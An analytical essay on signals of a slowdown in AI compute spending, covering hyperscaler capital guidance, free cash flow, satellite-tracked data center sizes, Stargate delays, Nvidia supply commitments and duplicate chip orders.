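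In July, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry overbuilt. She said the company would slow its purchases of processors, which make up most of its spending and have fairly short lead times, and could stretch out much of the construction. Weak demand should therefore show up first in chip purchases, and supplier delays in leases. Three-quarters of the $45.2 billion, or about $34 billion, is for short-lived assets, up from about $27 billion in the previous quarter and $17 billion a year earlier. Higher memory prices account for some of the increase, and Microsoft doesn't say how much of its leased capacity it counts as short-lived assets. Still, Microsoft would be unlikely to double its spending on servers if it were retreating from AI.

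Prices also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026, and Hood said in October that Microsoft had earned more per token than it expected. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48 percent in the quarter, and Hood forecast growth of 49 to 50 percent for the next.

New contracts look less healthy. Commercial bookings fell 12 percent from a year earlier. The backlog of orders Microsoft has accepted but not yet delivered was $677 billion, down from $678 billion three months before. Hood blamed the comparison with a year of unusually large Azure commitments, of which OpenAI's contracts were a big part. That explanation is reasonable for one quarter, but it will be harder to believe if the backlog shrinks for several quarters while deliveries are late, because supply delays should make the backlog grow.

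UDN reported that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing to Microsoft, fell about 5 percent after the announcement, so investors seem to have blamed the suppliers. Alphabet also spent less than analysts had expected, $51.4 billion against $55.1 billion, but left its forecast for the year unchanged. Microsoft's and Alphabet's shortfalls could be due to an industry-wide shortage of power and finished buildings, or to both companies quietly slowing their spending.

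The evidence favors a delay over a cut. If so, about $5 billion of postponed spending should appear in the first half of 2027, on top of what Microsoft would have spent anyway. If Microsoft postpones it again, outsiders won't be able to tell the delay from a cut until a full fiscal year has passed.

### Whether plans predict spending

*Expectations and Investment* (2016), by Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, used a quarterly survey of chief financial officers run from Duke University. It found that the officers' expected profit growth explained both their planned investment and their companies' later investment. These expectations also contained information that standard predictors, such as a company's stock market valuation, did not. But the officers' forecast errors were predictable from past profits, which suggests that they assumed recent trends would continue.

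If hyperscalers behave the same way, their guidance should be good at tracking spending in the middle of a boom and late at the turn. Their recent record fits the first half of that:

| Forecast, $ billion | First figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 118 | 125 (raised in October 2025) | +6% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 85 | 91–93 (raised in October 2025) | +8% |
| Microsoft, July–September 2025 | 30 | 34.9 (spent) | +16% |
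| Amazon, 2026 | 200 | 220 (October 2026) | +10% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 (October 2026) | +11% |
| Meta, 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 (October 2026) | +12% |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | 50 | 45.2 (spent) | −10% |

The 2025 entries come from Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*, the trading platform Moomoo's notes on Alphabet's call, and Directions on Microsoft (2025). Only the two Microsoft rows compare a forecast with actual spending. The others compare a forecast with a later one, and the 2026 rows may change again before the year's accounts close.

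Companies' early capital spending guidance was too low in six of seven cases, usually by about a tenth. An error that size would make 70 percent growth look like a little over 50 percent, so early guidance is accurate enough to tell a boom from a plateau. However, all seven cases come from a boom, and guidance can also fall, as Meta's did in 2022 and 2023.

Because companies have tended to raise their forecasts, an unchanged forecast suggests weaker spending than it appears to. In October 2025, Amazon and Alphabet both raised their forecasts for the year. Microsoft, which had said its capex growth would slow in fiscal 2026, now said it would speed up, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoftの7-9月期、AI・クラウド好調で予想上回る* (2025). In October 2026, Amazon and Alphabet kept their forecasts unchanged, Meta raised only the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its forecast. I would not put much weight on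 this, since the companies had already allowed for higher memory prices earlier in the year.

### Cash flow and the cost of outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it pays for property and equipment. While it is positive, a company can fund construction without outside money. If it turns negative, the company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and lenders and shareholders gain influence over its spending plans. A fall in free cash flow could therefore signal a cut before management lowers its spending forecast.

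In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at the four companies plus Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By October, according to Fitzgerald, quarterly free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months had dropped to $62 billion, from $151 billion three months earlier and $209 billion a year earlier.

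*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. In the spring of 2026, Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public. A second followed, at minus $9.1 billion, although a European fine and a stock of chips for sale to customers contributed to that shortfall. Microsoft still generated $18.6 billion and expects to stay positive through June 2027.

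The companies are already turning to outside money. Business Standard reports that Alphabet has borrowed and plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is considering a share sale of $95 billion. Alphabet's purchase commitments, which include energy and inventory as well as equipment, rose from more than $800 billion in July to $924 billion in October. Microsoft had $329 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun. These commitments make a sudden cut harder, so even a company that wants to spend less may take a while to do so.

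Falling free cash flow has so far been a poor predictor of slower capital spending, because capex is subtracted to calculate it. In October 2025 Amazon's free cash flow was down to about a third of its level a year earlier, as CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported, but Amazon's next capex forecast was 60 percent higher than its 2025 budget. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) points out that Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast in the same July report that showed its first quarter of negative free cash flow. A decline in free cash flow becomes informative only when outside investors start to object.

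### Two sell-offs

Shareholders have objected twice in 2026. Alphabet's stock fell nearly 7 percent in July, when the company also warned that capex in 2027 would be "significantly" higher, according to Fortune (2026). On October 29 the stock fell almost 13 percent, erasing $500 billion in Alphabet's worst trading day ever. Amazon then fell about 7 percent and Meta 6 percent. Microsoft's shares rose 2.6 percent in late trading after its report, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

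The one company with positive cash flow fared best, which fits the idea that investors are worried about funding. The pattern is less clear because Alphabet's search revenue grew 12 percent when analysts had expected 15, and Amazon missed expectations for both revenue and profit.

An earlier sell-off turned out to be a false alarm. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, nearly $600 billion, on January 27, 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips, but spending guidance then rose. By that October, Amazon and Alphabet had raised their forecasts for the year, and Microsoft had spent 16 percent more in a quarter than it planned. The four companies' first forecasts for 2026 totaled $640 billion or more.

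In 2025 the worry was that labs would not need the hardware, and the companies could ignore it because they were paying out of their own profits. In October 2026 the worry was how the companies would pay. A falling share price now directly raises the cost of building, because at a price 13 percent lower, Alphabet must issue 15 percent more shares to raise the same $85 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." None of the four companies has cut its plans in response, and one earlier case is too few to estimate how long such a response would take.

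### Where capex and training budgets part ways

Most of the money in this guidance doesn't pay for training frontier models, which is its main weakness as a signal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 20 to 30 percent of the AI computing in operation worldwide. Even some of those chips were running models for customers rather than training them. The percentage is a range because the worldwide total depends on how long chips take to go into service after a sale. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

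Training budgets could keep growing after capex levels off, because the labs could take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the labs held 25 percent of the total and kept tripling their own computing power while the total grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, their share would reach 50 percent after one year and 100 percent after two. A slowdown in capex could therefore have no visible effect on training for a year or more, but the labs would soon be unable to increase their share any further.

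Capex can also rise while training budgets stay flat. Microsoft said in July that nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue came from customers that don't build frontier models. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" and said he would sell to large buyers only if the price was right. A company with those priorities could add capacity for years to run office software and business applications.

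The four-company total also excludes some of the most important training hardware. xAI bought its own chips for Colossus. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI at Abilene, said on October 28 that it expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next, and that it will raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so it expects the peak by spring 2028.

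## Announced and observed sizes of AI data centers

A capex forecast covers everything a company builds. Individual sites show more directly where labs will train their next models, and outsiders can observe their construction. But headlines report sizes for both planned and finished buildings, and companies quote them in different units.

The size of an AI data center is usually given as electrical power. IT power is what the computing hardware alone can draw. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50 percent higher. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is 824 megawatts by IT power and about 1.2 gigawatts by total facility power. Figures below are IT power unless marked otherwise.

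### From a press release to a running cluster

A company can easily announce a data center's size before building it. In August 2025, the satellite-monitoring firm SynMax examined the site of "Frontier," a $25 billion, 1.4-gigawatt campus that the developer Vantage had just announced in Shackelford County, Texas. SynMax's *Data Center Expansion in Focus* reported no cleared land and called the target of opening in the second half of 2026 ambitious. The project went ahead and became part of Stargate, OpenAI's building program with Oracle and SoftBank. Builders were roofing the first building by April 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no power online in July.

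Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Builders usually size the generators to cover peak power, though less often at the largest sites. Permits show what a builder planned when it applied, so they go out of date when the plan changes. Company filings can be more informative. When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed the number of chips and the power of each phase of Colossus 2.

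Once construction starts, satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates a data center's power use from its visible cooling equipment, with an overhead for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once mistook a different kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Standard Amazon data centers have no visible outdoor cooling to count. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. It then estimates computing power from the chips each owner has been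 buying, which adds more uncertainty.

The last step, from a finished building to a running cluster, is the hardest to see from above. Epoch AI used infrared drone video to check Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. On August 31, 2026, the roof vents glowed on four tents full of chips but not on two neighboring tents. About 69 percent of the adjoining power plant's turbine capacity was running, which was consistent with four of the six tents being in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts only the four warm tents.

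Without independent evidence, outsiders depend on the owner's word for a data center's size. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite images showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch now estimates that the site was at 239 megawatts in January and 946 in June. Power supply gives only an upper limit on a site's size. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity at Colossus 2, well above what the chips could draw in June.

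Almost all public figures on these sites come from Epoch, so an error by Epoch can spread through most of what the public reads about the subject. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### The record for the largest site

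Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months. It listed each site's computing power over time, kept only the largest at each date, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these maximums. The table gives most of the records and all of the projections for 2027 and 2028.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents, June 2026 estimate | Later revision |
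|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 419,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | reached in June |
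| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 2.25 million at full size |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | |

Epoch estimated that its data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026, but the missing data has little effect on the record size because Epoch looks for the largest sites first. Revisions to the estimates are a bigger concern. Epoch expects a record figure to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and a factor of 1.3 is less than three months of growth. The estimate for Prometheus was off by a factor of 1.8, and the new figure means that Prometheus never held the record. That hardly changes the trend, since New Carlisle had reached 690,000 two months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows that the projection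 for Cedar Rapids fell by almost 40 percent in one day in October.

The record size did not change from June to November, as Epoch AI had expected. Colossus 2 was about a quarter above the fitted line when it took the record. By December 2026 the line had risen to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch had by then raised its figure for the site's power from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, enough for about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 was almost exactly on the line. In August, Epoch expected the site's third building to open in February 2027 and bring the site to 1.8 million. The line will then be at about 1.9 million.

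January 2028 is a better date for judging the series. The trend line will then be a little above 5 million, and Hyperion's 3.7 million would be near the bottom of the fit's 90% prediction interval. Epoch called this a return to trend, but it would mean growth of only about 2.2 times a year from July 2026. A record below 3.7 million then would therefore count as a slowdown. The outcome depends heavily on whether Meta finishes Hyperion on time, because Cedar Rapids is so much smaller.

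A plateau in spending is easier to see in power than in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so Epoch AI values every site at the same cost per gigawatt, and the power of the largest site is a rough measure of its cost. Epoch's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. New Carlisle was the largest site by power in early November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 has since overtaken it at 1,246. If no site passed about 1,500 megawatts by December 2027, growth in the largest site's power would meet the 20 percent rule for a plateau. Epoch projects 1,531 megawatts for the full Colossus 2 site, just above that threshold.

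Plans for 2028 already suggest slower growth in spending. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, planned to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,246 to 2,263 megawatts in about 17 months is a doubling every 20 months instead of every ten. But Epoch lists only sites where construction has started. A builder who cleared land in early 2027 and worked as fast as xAI did at Colossus 2 could still open a larger site by mid-2028.

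### How late the large sites ran

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast the month when each of five sites would pass a gigawatt of total facility power. Much of each site was already standing, so these were short-term forecasts. The dates in the third column use Epoch's later estimates and its usual allowance for overhead.

| Site | Forecast | Passed 1 gigawatt | Delay |
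|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | not by November 2026 | over 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not before 2027 | 8 months or more |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026, if the last buildings opened as Epoch estimates | 4 months |

All five sites were late, typically by four months or more. Some of the delay probably comes from Epoch correcting its own numbers, as at Prometheus. Even so, an observer who treated a one-quarter delay as a warning would have seen warnings at four of the five sites during a boom.

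Stargate has the widest gap between planned and built capacity. Its partners announced a $500 billion, 10-gigawatt program in January 2025. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported that by September they had plans for 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April 2026 with over 9 gigawatts of planned facility power. Abilene, the only site with any capacity running in April, now has about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 13 percent of the power planned for the seven sites, 22 months after the announcement. Epoch gave the same completion date, the fourth quarter of 2028, for five of the seven sites, so its dates are probably placeholders.

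Even the progress at Abilene is uncertain. In April, Epoch AI thought four buildings were running, but it now thinks only two were. It dates the third and fourth to late May. However, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (Cleanview, 2026) cites a June press release from the builder, Crusoe, as evidence that they were still offline, three months after the completion date in the building permits. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch's database reflected this seven weeks later.

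OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt site. The cancellation therefore reflected OpenAI's choice of location and was almost no evidence of how much anyone would build.

Amazon planned 30 buildings and 2.2 gigawatts of total power for New Carlisle, Indiana, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 818,000 H100-equivalents and a little over half of its planned power, and Epoch expects the rest in early 2028. The site reached that level in October 2026, four months after Epoch's June projection. According to satellite notes in the same source, when the site was at 910 megawatts, Amazon had cleared the land for buildings 19 to 32 but had not poured any foundations. Amazon could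 leave that land bare at little cost if it wanted to slow down.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that Prometheus, the first of several multi-gigawatt clusters, would come online in 2026. Part of it did, and Epoch counted 471 megawatts at the end of August. Epoch expects the full 1,022 megawatts only in the third quarter of 2028, when the power plant for the last tents is due. Musk's company advertised 550,000 chips for Colossus 2, but the phases in SpaceX's filing add up to about 440,000 by June 2026.

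### Microsoft's cancelled leases

In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity and had let preliminary agreements for more expire. They suggested that the company might have more capacity than it needed. A month later they reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. Epoch's images seemed to support these reports, since they showed that construction on the second phase of the Wisconsin site had paused in January.

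Microsoft's spending fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. It then rose to $24.2 billion and $34.9 billion in the next two quarters, and it has risen further in 2026. By October 2025 Microsoft was telling investors that it would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. The Wisconsin site, where work had stopped, is now the largest planned site that Epoch knows of.

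The analysts seem to have been right about the leases, but they read too much into them in February. In January, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI was taking its next projects to Oracle. In their March report, the analysts tied the retreat to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. They also found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. A cancelled lease shows that one tenant has changed its plans, but total demand has fallen only if the space stays empty. Waiting a month to see who took the leases would have been enough to dismiss the alarm.

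### Whether headline sizes come early

The announcement of an individual site usually comes close to the start of work or after it. Crusoe had been clearing land at Abilene for more than seven months before President Trump presented the project as part of Stargate. Work at four of the five sites announced in September 2025 began in the same quarter or the next one. Such announcements mostly publicize decisions that investors and builders have already made, so the announced sizes follow from the funding.

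Announced totals for whole programs are a poor early warning of a fall in spending, because companies tend to publicize increases but not cuts, so the public figure rarely falls. Stargate's $500 billion total was announced while its partners were still raising the first $100 billion, and it is weak evidence of how much they will raise. OpenAI and its partners also didn't have to withdraw the total when plans changed. After OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, the seven sites still added up to more than 9 gigawatts.

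The start of construction is a more useful signal. Companies have to pay to clear land and lay foundations, and satellite images can date both. Construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so sites under way in late 2026 largely determine capacity through 2028. If hyperscalers and labs started fewer large sites over two or three quarters, the record site size would stop growing a year or more later. Individual sites are too erratic to show such a slowdown, as the Wisconsin pause illustrates. Foundations are better evidence than cleared land, which commits a builder to little.

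### Where site size and training part ways

The number of chips at the largest site can differ from the number in the largest training run, because labs can spread a run over several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each combining several campuses. In Epoch's June figures, Google's campuses in Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln together had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, roughly three-quarters of what New Carlisle had. None of the four had more than 160,000, so a chart of the largest single site leaves them out.

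If training across distant data centers becomes routine, labs will have less reason to pay for one enormous site, and the record for the largest site could level off while training budgets keep growing. Epoch says that training runs linking campuses are uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below the frontier scale. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in multiple data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025, but neither company said how far apart the data centers were. Training across neighboring buildings is much easier than training across buildings in different states.

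The owner of a large site may also not need all of its computing power. xAI built Colossus 2 for its own models, but the site now also serves Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the three users split Colossus 2 equally, each would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 60 percent of what Anthropic has at New Carlisle. Abilene is the largest site Epoch tracks that serves a single lab, OpenAI, which can use it to answer customers' questions as well as to train models. A site's growth therefore shows that someone expects to sell or use its computing power, but it is weaker evidence about training.

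Training compute can grow faster than data centers because training runs are also getting longer. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year, and frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Together these imply 4.6-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. The power record has grown 2.3-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, not far from the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch gives for training costs. Some of this agreement may be luck, since labs don't train on the whole of the largest site.

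Longer runs will stop adding to the growth of training compute once frontier runs reach the nine-month limit, which Epoch AI expects around May 2027. Growth would then slow to a factor of about 3.3 a year for training compute and about 2.3 a year for the cost of the final run. Satellite images would not show this slowdown if builders kept enlarging their sites at the old pace.

Labs could make up the difference by building faster or by spreading runs across more clusters. Epoch also thinks that, with some engineering effort, they could add new chips partway through a run. A lab that did this at a site like Abilene could start a run in two buildings and finish it in eight, so the size of the site on any one date would be a poor measure of the compute used to train the model.

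## Chip orders, supplier commitments and rental prices

A data center can't train models until its accelerators are installed. Large accelerator orders take about half a year to arrive, and should therefore level off before the computing power of the largest site does. Most orders are private contracts, so outsiders must infer them from the accounts of the companies that sell chips.

### From the buyer to the factory

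Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produces the processors. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. TSMC or a contractor such as Amkor or SPIL then mounts the processor and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms make the base and test the finished part. A shortage at any step delays the finished chips, so Nvidia reserves capacity at every step long before it knows exactly what cloud companies and labs will buy.

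Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, Broadcom turns it into a chip that a factory can make, and TSMC makes it. Amazon develops its Trainium chips in-house with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

A seller's backlog is the orders it has not yet delivered, while its supply commitments are what it has promised to buy from its own suppliers. If customers cancel orders, the backlog can shrink, but the seller generally still has to honor its supply commitments.

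Only parts of the chip order backlog are public. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic disclosed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom in the filing for its stock market listing. Nvidia's closest equivalent to a backlog figure was its November 2025 claim, reported by Fortune (2025), to have "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over 14 months. The term has no accounting definition and may include purchases that customers have only discussed. Nvidia does report its supply commitments every quarter.

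### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, which is 12 percent more in total but only 4 percent more per week, because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Weekly revenue would rise from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia's forecast for the October quarter implied 12 percent growth without an extra week, and actual revenue was 7 percent above that forecast. If revenue exceeds the new forecast by the same percentage, weekly revenue will grow about 12 percent, down from 20 percent in the October quarter.

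Nvidia doesn't attribute this to demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, told analysts that customers want more than Nvidia can supply, and that the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, from about 70 percent to 75 percent. Kress has also been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang left in November.

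That forecast is hard to reconcile with the hyperscalers' plans. They account for 56 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If their purchases grew 37 percent in 2027, matching the rise in capital spending that Fitzgerald expects, sales to everyone else would have to more than double for Nvidia to grow 75 percent. Sales to these other customers, mostly smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, did almost triple in the past year. But many of the smaller cloud companies rely on borrowed money, so Nvidia's forecast depends as much on their access to credit as on Nvidia's ability to supply enough chips.

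The supply commitments have grown much faster than sales. The usual way to judge them is the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = supply commitments ÷ cost of revenue in the latest quarter

Cost of revenue is what Nvidia spent on the goods it sold in a quarter. It was about $29 billion in the October quarter, when the gross margin was 74.8 percent, so commitments of $390 billion would last about 13 quarters at that rate. The revenue and margins for the two earlier quarters also come from Nvidia.

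| Quarter ending | Revenue, $ billion | Cost of revenue, $ billion | Supply commitments, $ billion | Coverage, quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 20.4 | 119 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 24.1 | 279 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 29.2 | 390 | 13.4 |

Nvidia's coverage ratio has more than doubled since April, mostly because of memory contracts rather than greater confidence in future sales. Kress said that the jump in commitments to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement," according to Jon Peddie Research, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* also attributes most of the latest increase to long-term memory contracts. If a company that buys $10 billion of memory a quarter replaces two-quarter contracts with twelve-quarter ones, its commitments rise from $20 billion to $120 billion. At Nvidia's cost of revenue, that adds 3.4 quarters to the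 coverage ratio without any extra chip orders. Higher memory prices also raise the ratio, because they increase the value of the contracts at once but enter the cost of revenue only when Nvidia sells the finished products.

The years in which the commitments fall due are more informative than the total. The last column below is calculated from Nvidia's forecasts of revenue and gross margin.

| Period | Commitments due, $ billion | Expected cost of revenue, $ billion |
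|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to January 2027 | 69 | about 37 |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | 203 | 200 to 208 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 92 | no forecast |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | 26 | no forecast |

Nvidia has already committed to buy about as much for fiscal 2028 as it expects to need. The $69 billion due by January is nearly twice the cost of what it expects to sell by then, presumably because it is stocking up for later quarters. The commitments would cover about 8 quarters of these rising costs, compared with 13 quarters if costs stayed at last quarter's level.

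If Nvidia's weekly sales stayed at the level it forecasts for the current quarter, its cost of sales in fiscal 2028 would be around $133 billion, and its purchase commitments would exceed that by $70 billion. It might be able to postpone some deliveries or sell the memory to others. It would also have a strong incentive to keep customers buying, for example by helping them borrow. Large commitments can therefore keep sales up for a while after demand weakens. They can also lead to losses, such as Cisco's write-down in 2001 and Nvidia's inventory charges in 2022.

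The coverage ratio is a poor signal of a downturn for the same reason. When sales fall, the cost of revenue falls with them but the commitments don't, so the ratio rises. New commitments start to fall before the total does. If Nvidia used up commitments about as fast as it booked costs, it signed around $184 billion of new ones in the July quarter and $140 billion in the October quarter. That drop of about 24% isn't alarming, because the contracts are so large and irregular. But the commitments for fiscal 2029 should grow as that year approaches. If they are still near $92 billion in November 2027, Nvidia will have stopped planning for growth.

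### Orders that buyers don't intend to keep

A growing backlog can mislead because buyers may order more than they need during a shortage. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified rationing as one of four causes of the "bullwhip effect," the tendency of orders to swing more widely than the sales behind them. When a seller can't meet all its orders, it often delivers the same fraction of each, so a buyer who needs 100 chips and expects to get half will order 200. If every buyer does this, nobody gets a larger share, but the seller's order book doubles. Once supply improves, the buyers cancel the excess orders.

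Ordering the same chips from two sellers has the same effect. In the example below, buyers need exactly 100 chips every quarter. Deliveries fall short at first, so in the second and third quarters buyers order everything twice. In the fourth quarter supply catches up, and they cancel the duplicates, which are half of their orders from those two quarters.

| Quarter | Needed | Ordered | Delivered | Cancelled | Backlog at end | Chips buyers still need at end |
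|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 0 | 140 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 240 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

The backlog rises twelvefold and then collapses, even though the need for chips stays the same. A seller that based its own purchases on orders of 200 a quarter would have bought twice as much as it needed.

If buyers' needs had dropped to 80 in the third quarter and they had still placed each order twice, the backlog would have reached a record 200 even as demand fell by a fifth. Even without duplicate orders, a backlog keeps growing as long as new orders exceed deliveries, so it peaks after demand does.

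In *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005), Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck model a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. Customers who find both out of stock may order from each and later cancel one order. A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates both demand and the rate at which customers give up waiting. If demand is stable, it eventually builds too much capacity, though it can build too little in the short run. Cisco's write-down motivated the study, and Armony and Plambeck concluded that the economic downturn alone didn't explain the company's losses.

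Outsiders can't see how many AI chip orders are duplicates, but some published figures are hard to reconcile. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian suppliers, thinks OpenAI will want around 12 million TPUs and Anthropic around 14 million in 2028 and 2029 combined, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He also expects Google to ship 30 to 33 million TPUs in those two years. That would leave 4 to 7 million for Google itself and all other customers, fewer than he expects Google to ship in 2027 alone. Shipments may be much higher than he expects, or the labs may be asking for more chips than they will take, from Google as well as from Nvidia and the cloud companies.

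Duplicate ordering makes sense only when buyers can cancel at little cost. Five-year leases such as Anthropic's should discourage it, and a lab can't easily return chips that Broadcom designed for it alone. Orders for Nvidia's standard products are easier to shift to another buyer, so cancellations are less of a problem for the seller and buyers are more tempted to cancel.

Price changes, another of the causes in the 1997 paper, may be inflating orders. Nvidia has been honoring old prices on existing orders even though its costs have risen, and it plans new prices for fiscal 2028. Customers who expect to pay more next year have a reason to order now, so some of the orders in late 2026 may be ones they would otherwise have placed in 2027.

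### Shipments count chips after the sale

Epoch AI's chip sales series counts only delivered chips, so duplicate orders don't inflate it. But it can't show a slowdown before revenue does, because Epoch derives it from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch estimates how much of the company's quarterly AI chip revenue came from each chip model, then uses chip prices to calculate how many were sold. It checked this method against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025.

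The series is still useful because it converts different chips into computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 681,000 in the fourth, a fall of 14 percent. Buyers were switching to a new model, the B200, and Nvidia sold about 200,000 of those in the fourth quarter. Sales of the older models alone would have looked like the start of a slump.

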